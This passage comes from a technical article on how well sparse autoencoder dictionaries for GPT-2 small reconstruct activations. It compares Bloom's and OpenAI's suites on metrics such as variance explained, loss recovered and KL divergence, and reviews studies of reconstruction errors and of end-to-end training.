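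The share of the gap due to the activation function may depend on the dictionaries. Yin and colleagues took ReLU dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, replaced ReLU with a function whose shape could change, and trained them further. This closed about 80% of the error gap to top-k dictionaries with the same L0. The learned function developed a jump near zero, so any latent that fires does so with some strength. In one such dictionary, further training with the function held fixed gave only 7% of the improvement.

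Better reconstruction does not necessarily make latents easier for people to understand. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a report on dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, summarizes a study in which human raters judged latents from top-k, Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries. JumpReLU is another threshold rule, similar to ProLU. The ratings hardly differed between the three types, and neither did the scores of automatically written explanations. The study did not include ordinary ReLU dictionaries, but Gao and colleagues compared these with top-k and found some evidence in favor of top-k. Simple explanations based on token patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of a top-k latent's activations as of a ReLU latent's, with slightly worse precision.

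### Probes for known features

Reconstruction error doesn't show whether a dictionary contains the features researchers are looking for, so Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some concern a text's meaning, such as the sentiment of a product review, the topic of a news story or a person's occupation. Others concern its form, such as its language or whether it is encoded in base64, which writes data as letters and digits.

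For each task, they took one latent at a time and fitted a logistic probe, a classifier that here has a single weight *w* and a constant *b*. The score for the task is the lowest cross-entropy that any latent achieved:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\left(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\right)\right]$$

Here *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *σ* turns any number into a probability. A low score means that one latent alone nearly determines the answer.

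On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally scored better. Raising *k* improved scores at first and then worsened them, including at *k* = 512, which is close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Top-k dictionaries generally scored better than ReLU ones, and both scored substantially better than the coordinates of the residual stream.

Two details of the method weaken this as evidence for an inventory. The score takes the best of all candidates, and the best of 131,072 latents has an advantage over the best of 768 coordinates even if the latents are no better individually. The probe also uses a latent's value before the top-k step, so a latent can separate French from English very well in this test and still be set to zero on many French tokens. The test shows that the encoder has a useful direction for the task, but the sparse code that users see on a dashboard may not preserve it.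 Gao and colleagues add that the measure is quite noisy and depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A dictionary could do well on all 61 tasks and still lack thousands of features that nobody tested.

### The effects of removing a latent

Gao and colleagues also tested how latents affect the model's output. They reasoned that if the model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should affect few of its predictions. Using dictionaries for the output of block 8, they removed the latents at a token one at a time and recorded how the score of every vocabulary token changed at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. They then subtracted the median change at each position from the changes there, because raising all scores equally does not affect the probabilities.

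With *V* vocabulary tokens and *T* = 16 positions, this gives a list *δ* of *V* × *T* changes. The measure is

$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

where ‖*δ*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖*δ*‖<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of their squares. The squared ratio works as an effective count. For the changes (2, 0, 0, 0) it is (2/2)² = 1, or 25% of the list. For (2, 2, 0, 0) it is 16/8 = 2, or 50%, and for four equal changes it is 4, or 100%.

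Latents scored 10–14%, and coordinates of the residual stream about 60%. Random changes drawn from a normal distribution would score 2/π, or about 64%, so the effects of removing a coordinate are almost as diffuse as noise. Removing a latent has much more specific effects, but with GPT-2 small's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, 10–14% still corresponds to about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position. Gao and colleagues observed that the effects were often interpretable, and described a latent for text inside quotation marks that promotes the tokens that close them. The measure doesn't test for interpretability, since a latent that affected a small, arbitrary set of tokens could score just as well.

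As *k* increased, effects became sparser up to a point before 512, and probe scores also improved at first. The released suite's *k* of 32 is therefore probably not the best choice on either measure. Explanations based on token patterns become less accurate as more latents are active, so a low *k* is better for them.

### A fixed *k* and short contexts

Top-k dictionaries use exactly *k* latents on every token, no matter how many are needed. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to fix only the average number per token. They found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features there, but these tokens get no more latents than the first. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so the number of latents can vary between tokens.

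It may also be possible to improve the released dictionaries at the same average sparsity. Yin and colleagues replaced the top-k rule in OpenAI's layer 6 dictionary with their adjustable function, which doesn't fix the number of active latents on each token. After further training, the squared error was 9% lower and L0 was still 32. Some of this gain may come from the extra training or from better latent values, so the result doesn't show how much of the error was due to fixing *k*.

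A dictionary also adapts to the *k* used in training. Gao and colleagues changed *k* after training and found that slightly higher values still reduced the reconstruction error, but larger increases raised it substantially, because training had never combined the extra latents with the first *k*. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many active latents and given one eighth of the weight, largely solved the problem but slightly reduced accuracy at the original *k*. Using the right activation function therefore matters in practice, because running a plain top-k dictionary with a ReLU activates every latent with a positive encoder output, which can be far more than the 32 used in training.

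The last limit is that the training passages were only 64 tokens long. Gao and colleagues suspected that this was too short for the most interesting behaviour of GPT-4, a much larger model on which they also trained dictionaries. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 small may also deteriorate beyond their training length, as Bloom's do, in which case the deterioration would start at position 65.

The dictionaries are often used on text that runs well beyond their training range of 64 tokens. Neuronpedia built its dashboards for the layer 8 dictionary from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, so half of the positions lie outside that range. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* averages latents over whole passages with a median length of 104 words, and a few of its passages exceed GPT-2 small's limit of 1,024 tokens.

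## How well the dictionaries reconstruct each layer

A dictionary's features can only cover what the dictionary reconstructs, so reconstruction is an early test of how well the suites serve as an inventory of features. Some measures compare the reconstruction with the original activation. Others replace the activation with the reconstruction in GPT-2 small and record how much worse the model predicts text. Bloom's dictionaries match the original activations well at every layer, but using their reconstructions worsens the model's predictions only a little in the earliest layers and considerably more in the last ones.

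### Variance explained

Variance explained compares the squared error of the reconstructions with the spread of the activations around their mean *x̄*:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A dictionary that always returned the mean activation would explain 0% of the variance, and a perfect one would explain 100%. Gao and colleagues report the normalised squared error, which is one minus the fraction of variance explained, so 93% of variance explained corresponds to an error of 0.07.

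Failing to subtract the mean when calculating explained variance can inflate the score. Suppose the activations are just the numbers 9 and 11, and each reconstruction is off by 0.5. The squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 1, so the dictionary explains 75% of the variance. If the mean isn't subtracted, the error is divided by the average squared activation, 101, and the score rises to 99.8%. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher who tried to reproduce Bloom's figures, noticed that Bloom's code left this step out. Bloom agreed, recalculated two layers with the mean subtracted, and got very similar results.

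The order of averaging also affects the score. Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out that some tools compute the ratio for each token and then average the ratios. These include SAELens, the library that grew out of Bloom's code, and SAEBench, an evaluation suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). If one token has a squared distance from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5, the formula above gives 90%, but computing the score per token and then averaging gives 70%. In Heimersheim's tests the two versions were roughly proportional within a layer, but the proportion differed between layers. Either version is fine for comparing dictionaries at one layer, as long as everyone uses the same version.

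Simple clustering can also explain most of the variance. Heimersheim sorted activations of Pythia-70m into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, which explained 72–87% of the variance. This method uses the equivalent of one latent per token and never breaks an activation into parts. Combining the clusters with a few of the directions in which the activations vary most did about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. Heimersheim didn't take the result as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders, but it does mean that variance explained can't show that activations are sums of features.

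### Loss increase, KL divergence and loss recovered

GPT-2 small's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. To measure the loss increase, a researcher replaces the residual stream at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, runs the remaining blocks as usual, and subtracts the original loss from the new one. An increase of 0.02 means the geometric mean of *p* fell by about 2%, and an increase of 0.24 means it fell by about 21%.

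The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. KL divergence compares all the probabilities that the model assigns with the original activation, *p*, and with the reconstruction, *q*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If a reconstruction changes the probabilities of three tokens from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and the first token is correct, the loss stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.04. If text followed GPT-2 small's original probabilities exactly, the average increase in loss would equal the average KL divergence.

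Loss recovered turns the loss increase into a percentage. The baseline is the loss after deletion, when a researcher replaces the whole residual stream at that layer with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Measuring loss recovered against deletion of the residual stream makes these dictionaries look better, because deletion removes everything the model has computed so far. For Bloom's layer 8 dictionary, Yin and colleagues measured a loss increase of 0.156 and a loss recovered of 98.0%. If 0.156 is 2% of the increase caused by deletion, then deletion adds about 7.8. That raises the loss from about 3.3 to about 11.1, which is higher than the 10.8 that would result from assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary. A dictionary that increased the loss five times as much as Bloom's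 would still score 90%.

The same percentage of loss recovered can also mean different increases in loss at different layers, because it is measured against the effect of deleting the activations. Deletion raises the loss by about 4.7 at layer 2 and about 10 at layer 6. Bloom's dictionaries for these layers both recover 98.6% of the loss, but the layer 2 dictionary raises it by 0.066 and the layer 6 dictionary by 0.142.

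Bloom had already warned in *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* that this score makes dictionaries look better than they are. It was originally used for MLP dictionaries, where it made more sense because deleting an MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream in place. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. Their largest dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss matched what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

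### Figures for each layer

Bloom published figures for all twelve dictionaries in 2024. Yin and colleagues evaluated the same dictionaries in 2026 with SAEBench's core tests. Using 128-token passages from OpenWebText, they measured losses on about 410,000 tokens and reconstruction errors on about 4.1 million. Bloom is a co-author of SAEBench but took no part in the 2026 evaluation.

The table's figures for variance explained and loss come from Bloom, and the rest come from Yin and colleagues. Each layer number refers to the block whose input the dictionary reconstructs. Bloom reports a loss of 3.3 for the original model.

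| Layer | Variance explained | Loss | L0 | Squared error | Loss increase | KL divergence | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 3.32 | 13 | 0.00014 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 98.37% | 3.33 | 15 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 98.07% | 3.37 | 19 | 0.039 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 96.97% | 3.48 | 26 | 0.067 | 0.162 | 0.178 | 98.4% |
| 4 | 95.77% | 3.44 | 34 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.147 | 99.1% |
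| 5 | 94.90% | 3.45 | 44 | 0.152 | 0.141 | 0.163 | 98.9% |
| 6 | 93.90% | 3.44 | 52 | 0.214 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 98.6% |
| 7 | 93.08% | 3.45 | 59 | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.178 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 92.57% | 3.45 | 67 | 0.428 | 0.156 | 0.181 | 98.0% |
| 9 | 92.05% | 3.45 | 72 | 0.633 | 0.162 | 0.187 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 91.12% | 3.52 | 55 | 1.114 | 0.211 | 0.238 | 97.4% |
| 11 | 93.30% | 3.57 | 60 | 1.757 | 0.243 | 0.265 | 96.3% |

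The two sets of figures agree well. Subtracting 3.3, a rounded number, from Bloom's losses gives increases within about 0.03 of the later figures at every layer.

The squared errors are almost certainly averages over the 768 coordinates, although Yin and colleagues describe them as sums. Marks, who averaged over coordinates, measured 0.81 at layer 7, on longer passages that the dictionary reconstructs less well. If Yin and colleagues' 0.299 were a sum, the average would be about 0.0004, about 2,000 times smaller than Marks's figure. Squared errors are a poor way to compare layers, because activation vectors get longer with depth. From layer 1 to layer 11, the squared error grows 65-fold, while the unexplained share of the variance grows only about fourfold, from 1.6% to 6.7%.

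Layer 11's dictionary explains more of the variance than layer 10's but raises the loss by more, so users can't tell from variance explained which layer's dictionary is most faithful to the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's suite with 32,768 latents and *k* = 32. The normalised error rose with depth and then fell over the last two layers, while the damage to predictions kept growing. One plausible reason is that few or no blocks remain after these layers, so an error there affects the scores for the next token almost directly.

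The first token of each passage is an even clearer example. OpenAI's dictionaries reconstruct its very long activation with an unusually low normalised error, but the reconstruction harms predictions there much more than at other positions. An activation ten times as long as an ordinary one has 100 times the squared length, so a normalised error of 1% is as large as the ordinary activation's entire squared length. Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component is mainly used by attention at later tokens, and that the model may subtract it before making its prediction.

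### The two suites at the same point

Yin and colleagues also evaluated OpenAI's dictionary for the output of block 6. They list it beside Bloom's dictionary for layer 6, but the right comparison is with Bloom's layer 7, because the two suites number their layers differently. They multiply the errors in one table by 100, so their figure of 29.44 for OpenAI's dictionary is 0.294 on the scale used above.

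| | L0 | Width | Squared error | Loss increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, input of block 7 | 59 | 24,576 | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.178 |
| OpenAI, output of block 6 | 32 | 32,768 | 0.294 | 0.114 | 0.134 |

OpenAI's dictionary has about the same squared error as Bloom's with slightly more than half as many active latents, and it raises the loss by 25% less. If the layers were matched by label instead, its error would appear 37% higher than Bloom's. OpenAI's dictionary rescales the activations internally, so the squared errors, unlike the loss figures, are comparable only if Yin and colleagues measured both on the activations' original scale.

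The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the top-k rule, because OpenAI's dictionary is also a third wider and was trained differently. The test passages were twice as long as the 64-token passages OpenAI trained on, but no longer than the ones Bloom trained on. If that affected the result, it probably worked against OpenAI's dictionary.

### Refitting the activation function

Some of the damage is easy to repair. Yin and colleagues also fitted their adjustable activation function to each of Bloom's dictionaries. All latents share this function, which is a ratio of two polynomials, adds only 20 parameters and starts out identical to ReLU. They then trained each whole dictionary on about 20 million more tokens, keeping L0 close to its original value. Each run for GPT-2 small took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card.

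Every layer improved. The loss increase fell by 17% at layer 1 and by 29–64% at the others:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.066 | 0.162 | 0.124 | 0.141 | 0.142 | 0.153 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.211 | 0.243 |
| Refitted | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.143 | 0.168 |

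Refitting changed layer 3 the most. In both Bloom's figures and the later evaluation, the original dictionary for layer 3 increases the loss more than the one for layer 4. After refitting, layer 3's loss increase falls between those of its neighbours, so the earlier excess came from the dictionary and not from the model. Refitting cut the loss increase at layer 3 by 64% but the squared error by only 4%, so errors of nearly the same size can raise the loss by very different amounts.

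Refitting also narrows the gap between the suites. At the point where both can be compared, Bloom's refitted dictionary raises the loss by 0.103 and OpenAI's by 0.096, though Bloom's still uses nearly twice as many latents.

Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the new function, because Yin and colleagues didn't run a control for GPT-2 small that kept the function fixed during that training. They drew both the training and test text from OpenWebText and don't say whether the two overlapped, though they do say there was no overlap for the other models they studied. At layer 6, the share of latents that fired at least once during the evaluation fell from 100% to 92%. Most people who use Bloom's suite use the original dictionaries, to which the original figures apply.

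### Text beyond the training length

All the losses above come from short passages. The failure on longer text came to light in the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, when Marks picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random and evaluated them with separate code. On OpenWebText, the results were:

| | Layer 1, Bloom | Layer 1, Marks | Layer 7, Bloom | Layer 7, Marks |
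|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 98% | 95% | 93% | 86% |
| L0 | 15 | 15 | 57 | 59 |
| Latents alive | 83% | 46% | 100% | 96% |
| Loss | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

Marks thought a bug was equally likely on either side. The agreement on L0 suggested that both were using the same dictionaries and the same kind of activations. The difference in live latents was easy to explain, because Marks had counted them on only 8,192 tokens, too few for rare latents to fire. But the difference in loss was alarming. Marks wondered whether Bloom's average included padding, the filler tokens used to bring short passages to a fixed length, which could have made the loss look better than it was.

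Bloom ran a more thorough evaluation and again found low losses. GPT-2 small also seemed to generate text about as well as usual with a dictionary in place, which Bloom thought ruled out losses as high as Marks's. Bloom suspected that Marks was reading the wrong activations or using different text. Marks had already checked the activations, and switching to OpenWebText made the losses slightly worse. Bloom then loaded one of Marks's own dictionaries, got poor results, and blamed how Marks's code handled the offset *c*. That explanation worked for only some of the dictionaries, and Bloom withdrew it.

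The dispute ended when Riggs traced the difference to passage length. Bloom had evaluated only on 128-token passages, while Marks had used passages of any length.

Marks guessed that the Pythia dictionary may have avoided this failure because Pythia has no learned position vectors and instead encodes position by rotating vectors inside attention, or because Marks had trained on passages of varying length, with padding. Another commenter thought the failure probably came from combining learned position vectors with short training passages, and that changing either would prevent it. That explanation fits the larger failure at layer 1, since the position vector probably makes up more of the stream before later blocks have added their output. Bloom was surprised by the effect and planned to train on longer passages.

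Other measures would have made the failure look much milder. At layer 1, variance explained fell only from 98% to 95%, while the loss almost doubled. At layer 7, the loss rose by about 1.1, which cuts the average probability of the correct token to about a third of its previous value. But deleting the stream there raises the loss by about 10, so the dictionary would have scored roughly 89% on loss recovered.

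Marks suggested reporting the loss increase both at the training length and on text of arbitrary length, and warned that on ordinary inputs "things will go off the rails pretty quickly". Any claim of coverage for Bloom's suite therefore applies only to the first 128 positions.

### How much loss is acceptable

Bloom's post described the reconstruction scores as "pretty good" because the loss stayed below 3.6. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that an increase of 0.3 was substantial. On the Pile, a large collection of training text, that was roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. By that comparison, inserting a single dictionary could raise the loss as much as making the model nearly seven times smaller.

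Another commenter guessed that something like this was true, but said the numbers weren't directly comparable because the models used different text and tokenizers. There was also no smaller GPT-2 to compare with, so the commenter suggested inserting dictionaries into GPT-2 Medium and Large and comparing the results with the smaller models in the family. A later reply reported that in one layer of GPT-2 small, the loss stayed similar on most examples but rose sharply on a long tail of them. If that holds generally, the loss rises by less than the average of 0.15 on most examples and by much more on some.

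Every published figure was for one dictionary at a time. Bushnaq also objected that the errors of several dictionaries used at once would add up, possibly faster than linearly, unless the dictionaries all missed roughly the same information. Bloom had never run more than one at once, but had seen errors from earlier layers propagate to later ones. If the increases that Yin and colleagues measured added up, the twelve dictionaries together would raise the loss by 1.6, which cuts the average probability of the correct token to about a fifth of its original value. With the refitted dictionaries, the sum would be 1.0. These sums are only illustrations, because errors could overlap or amplify each other. But a layer-by-layer inventory needs all twelve dictionaries, so their joint effect matters more than the effect of any one.

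Bloom accepted the criticism and proposed saying instead that the scores were good compared with earlier results. Bloom compared the dictionaries to DNA sequencing, where one or two wrong letters in a gene can kill the bacterium that receives it. Similarly, a fairly accurate reconstruction of an activation could still cause a large loss.

Another researcher asked whether the loss increase should decide the value of the whole approach. A dictionary would need to match the original model on all text only if it were meant to replace the model completely. Explaining a narrow task, monitoring a model or steering its behaviour might need much less. Bushnaq replied that without good reconstruction across all text, there was little reason to trust that the latents were the variables the model computes with. Perfect reconstruction is trivial on a narrow enough set of inputs. With a single token, one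 could call the entire activation vector a feature and describe every later layer in terms of it, but the explanation would fail on any other input. Bushnaq thought that a network must reuse general algorithms across tasks, so a different set of features for each task would probably miss them. Bushnaq therefore considered good reconstruction on all text necessary but not sufficient.

The other researcher doubted that networks work this way. Large models' abilities might come from a huge number of simple heuristics, in which case narrow explanations could be correct. Some explanations of narrow tasks also generalise fairly well beyond the examples used to find them.

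In small experiments described in the thread, the amount of reconstruction needed depended on the task. In one attempt to explain a circuit, a dictionary with an L0 of 50, cut to its ten strongest latents, worked better than one trained to an L0 of 10, which means much of the reconstruction was unnecessary for that task. In another, three latents were enough to keep an attention head focused on "Mary" instead of "John", but the head needed more for the finer distinction between "Mary" and "Martha".

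For work on single tasks, a loss increase of 0.15 may be tolerable. But the claim that a suite is an inventory of the model's features concerns everything the model does, so Bushnaq's standard is appropriate for it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark, in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that inserting reconstructions still raises the loss significantly, even for dictionaries trained using the language model's own gradients. They reduce the damage by fine-tuning the language model around a finished dictionary. This may give a more useful combination of model and dictionary, but it would not meet Bushnaq's standard, because the dictionary then describes the altered model, not the original.

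## What the reconstruction error does to the model

The loss increase measures how much a dictionary's errors harm GPT-2 small's predictions, but it doesn't show whether other errors of the same size would do as much harm. Experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that the model uses much of what a dictionary misses in an activation, so an inventory probably can't leave it out as harmless noise.

### Reconstructions and random errors

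In March 2024, a month after Bloom released the suite, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compared the suite's reconstruction errors with random ones. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, changing the residual stream on every token, one layer at a time. The main comparison was between replacing each activation *x* with its reconstruction *x̂* and replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from *x*. Other substitutions tested whether the length of the reconstruction vector mattered.

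| Replacement for *x* | Average KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| The reconstruction *x̂* | High |
| A random vector at the same distance from *x* | Much lower |
| A random vector at the same angle to *x* | About the same as the row above |
| *x* itself, rescaled to the length of *x̂* | Almost zero |
| *x̂*, rescaled to the length of *x* | Slightly higher than for *x̂* |

Reconstructions changed the predictions more than random vectors did at every layer. Across layers, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and the loss increase was two to four times as high. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher, so the gap did not come from a few outlier tokens.

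Gurnee repeated the test with a substitution at token 32 only, because reconstruction errors on neighbouring tokens might have reinforced each other, whereas random errors are independent. The KL divergence was lower overall, but reconstructions still had more than twice the effect of random vectors, both at that token and at the next. The only exception was the next token at layer 11, where a single block remains to carry information between positions.

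The results varied widely between tokens. At one position in layer 6, Gurnee compared each reconstruction with 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random vector, while many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between reconstruction and random damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, but the gap did not correlate with how common a token was.

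Gurnee concluded that shrinkage was not responsible, since changing the length of *x* did almost nothing. This result rules out shrinkage that affects all latents equally. In the comments, a developer of the shrinkage correction described earlier noted that the correction does more than restore the overall length. Gurnee agreed that uneven shrinkage, which also changes the direction of a reconstruction, could still play a part.

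Gurnee also suggested that the L1 penalty discourages dictionaries from representing properties that are present on nearly every token. The position vectors of GPT-2 small span about 20 dimensions, so Gurnee reasoned that describing a position accurately would take 20 active latents. That estimate seems too high, because a latent could represent one position or a short range of positions. Bloom's layer 0 dictionary explains 99% of the variance with about 13 active latents.

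Gurnee also questioned the comparison itself. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500, and the other 500 have no effect on the model's output. On average, half the squared length of a random error would fall in those other 500. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so a random error would raise it about half as much as an equally long error confined to the dimensions that vary. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require 78% of the dimensions to have no effect.

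One commenter thought the result might even count in favour of the dictionaries. The commenter suggested that later blocks respond to particular directions and filter out small disturbances in them. A random error would spread thinly over all these directions and be filtered out, but an error in the value of a correctly learned latent would be concentrated in one direction and get through. Gurnee replied that this should make reconstructions consistently worse than random vectors, which they were not. The explanation also assumes that the dictionary has the right directions and only gets their values wrong.

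### Random errors that resemble real activations

Later in 2024, Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with random errors that follow the shape of the activations. They added a step of length *α* in a direction *d*:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d, \qquad d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}$$

In one version, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are real activations from other tokens. In the other, they are drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. If activations are sums of features plus a fixed offset, subtracting one from another cancels the offset and leaves a mixture of feature directions.

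Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier moved *x* directly towards another activation. Moving in that direction, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*, partly erases the original activation, which turned out to have a larger effect than adding something unrelated. Taking the direction from two other activations avoids this.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that Bloom's reconstructions change the predictions much more than uniformly random errors do. The more realistic errors generally gave a KL divergence closer to that of the reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same for dictionaries with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably between layers, however, and the forum version of *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* did not establish whether the baseline, the dictionaries or the layers themselves were responsible. Engels, Smith and Tegmark later wrote that the effect "disappears"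 with the new baseline, which is too strong for the model as a whole.

The better baseline explains most of the anomaly at layer 6, but the reconstruction error there is still harmful. It does about as much damage as an error of the same length made from ordinary differences between activations.

Real activations also appear to have structure that a list of active latents does not capture. Small changes to a real activation barely affect the model's output until they reach a certain size, so the activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding latents together. These activations were more realistic when their latents matched the statistics and geometry of real ones, but they still lacked plateaus.

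### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

If errors of the same size can harm the model by different amounts, training could aim to reduce that harm directly. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 small. The ordinary kind is trained to minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty, as Bloom's dictionaries are.

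An end-to-end dictionary does not have to reproduce *x* at all. Training inserts *x̂* into the model, runs the remaining blocks, and compares the resulting probabilities *ŷ* with the original probabilities *y*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi \sum_i z_i$$

The second term is the L1 penalty again, with coefficient *φ*. GPT-2 small's own weights stay fixed, and only the dictionary learns. But the remaining blocks might reach the right output by a different route from the one the model normally takes. To discourage this, the third kind also penalises changes to the residual stream at later layers:

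$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

Here *l* is the dictionary's layer, *L* is the number of layers, and *x*<sup>(k)</sup> and *x̂*<sup>(k)</sup> are the activations at layer *k* without and with the dictionary. The sum starts one layer after the dictionary, so no term directly measures how accurately the dictionary reconstructs *x*. The "ds" stands for "downstream".

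Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries with 46,080 latents for the inputs of blocks 2, 6 and 10, on about 410 million tokens in passages of 1,024. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. The weights are on Hugging Face, and Neuronpedia has dashboards for them. The table compares dictionaries with similar loss increases. A latent counts as live if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens. The last column gives the average length of a reconstruction relative to the original, excluding the first token of each passage.

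| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 | 98% |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 | 67% |
| 2 | End-to-end, downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 | 74% |
| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 | 92% |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 | 31% |
| 6 | End-to-end, downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 | 56% |
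| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 | 91% |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 | 15% |
| 10 | End-to-end, downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 | 32% |

For a similar loss increase, the end-to-end dictionaries need at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary ones, and fewer live latents in total. At the same L0, for values between 50 and 300, their loss increase at layer 6 was less than 45% of the ordinary dictionary's. Making the ordinary dictionary wider or training it for twice as long did not noticeably help.

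Some of this advantage may come from using an ordinary ReLU dictionary as the baseline. OpenAI's top-k dictionary for the output of block 6 was also trained on squared error, and it raises the loss by 0.114 with 32 active latents. That is about as good as the end-to-end results for the input of block 6. The comparison is rough, because the top-k result is from one block later and was measured on 128-token passages, while Braun and colleagues used 1,024-token passages.

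The drawback of plain end-to-end training is a poor copy of the activation. At layer 10, the reconstruction is on average 15% as long as the original. The model can still work with such a short vector because each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, but an update of the usual size is then almost seven times as large relative to the vector it is added to. The reconstructions also point in less accurate directions. In later layers, the plain end-to-end dictionary leaves the residual stream far from its usual state, while the downstream version keeps it about as close as an ordinary dictionary does.

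The learned directions also differ. Ordinary latents lie closer to their nearest neighbours in the same dictionary than end-to-end latents do, which suggests that ordinary training divides properties more finely. At layer 6, for example, the ordinary dictionary has separate latents for "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by", while the downstream dictionary has latents that respond to "by" or "from" in many contexts. Plain end-to-end directions mostly don't resemble ordinary ones, and a second training run finds quite different directions from the first. Downstream directions are more stable between runs and closer to the ordinary ones, although one group of them has no close match in the ordinary dictionary.

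Braun and colleagues traced one difference between the dictionaries at layer 10 to a component of the activations that the model hardly uses. One cluster contained 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and only two from the downstream one. The latents' directions in this cluster point partly away from the direction in which activations vary most, which is almost identical to the direction of the very long activation at the first token. The downstream dictionary reproduces the component along this direction well at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). When Braun and colleagues replaced the component at all later tokens with values from other text, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other direction among the 30 with the most variance.

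An ordinary dictionary can therefore use many latents to describe variation that barely affects the output, and still miss variation that affects it more. Bloom's and OpenAI's suites are both trained on squared error, so they may not be reliable inventories of what GPT-2 small uses.

End-to-end training does not clearly solve the problem. Lee and Heimersheim added the directions of latents that were not active on a passage to the stream at layer 6. At a similar L0, plain end-to-end latents changed the predictions least of the three kinds, and downstream latents changed them no more than ordinary ones did. The comparison may be unfair, since end-to-end dictionaries preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. But the forum version of *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* suggests another explanation, that a plain end-to-end dictionary may keep the output intact by using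 parts of the space that real activations rarely occupy. In that case, a low loss increase would not show that its latents are the model's own features.

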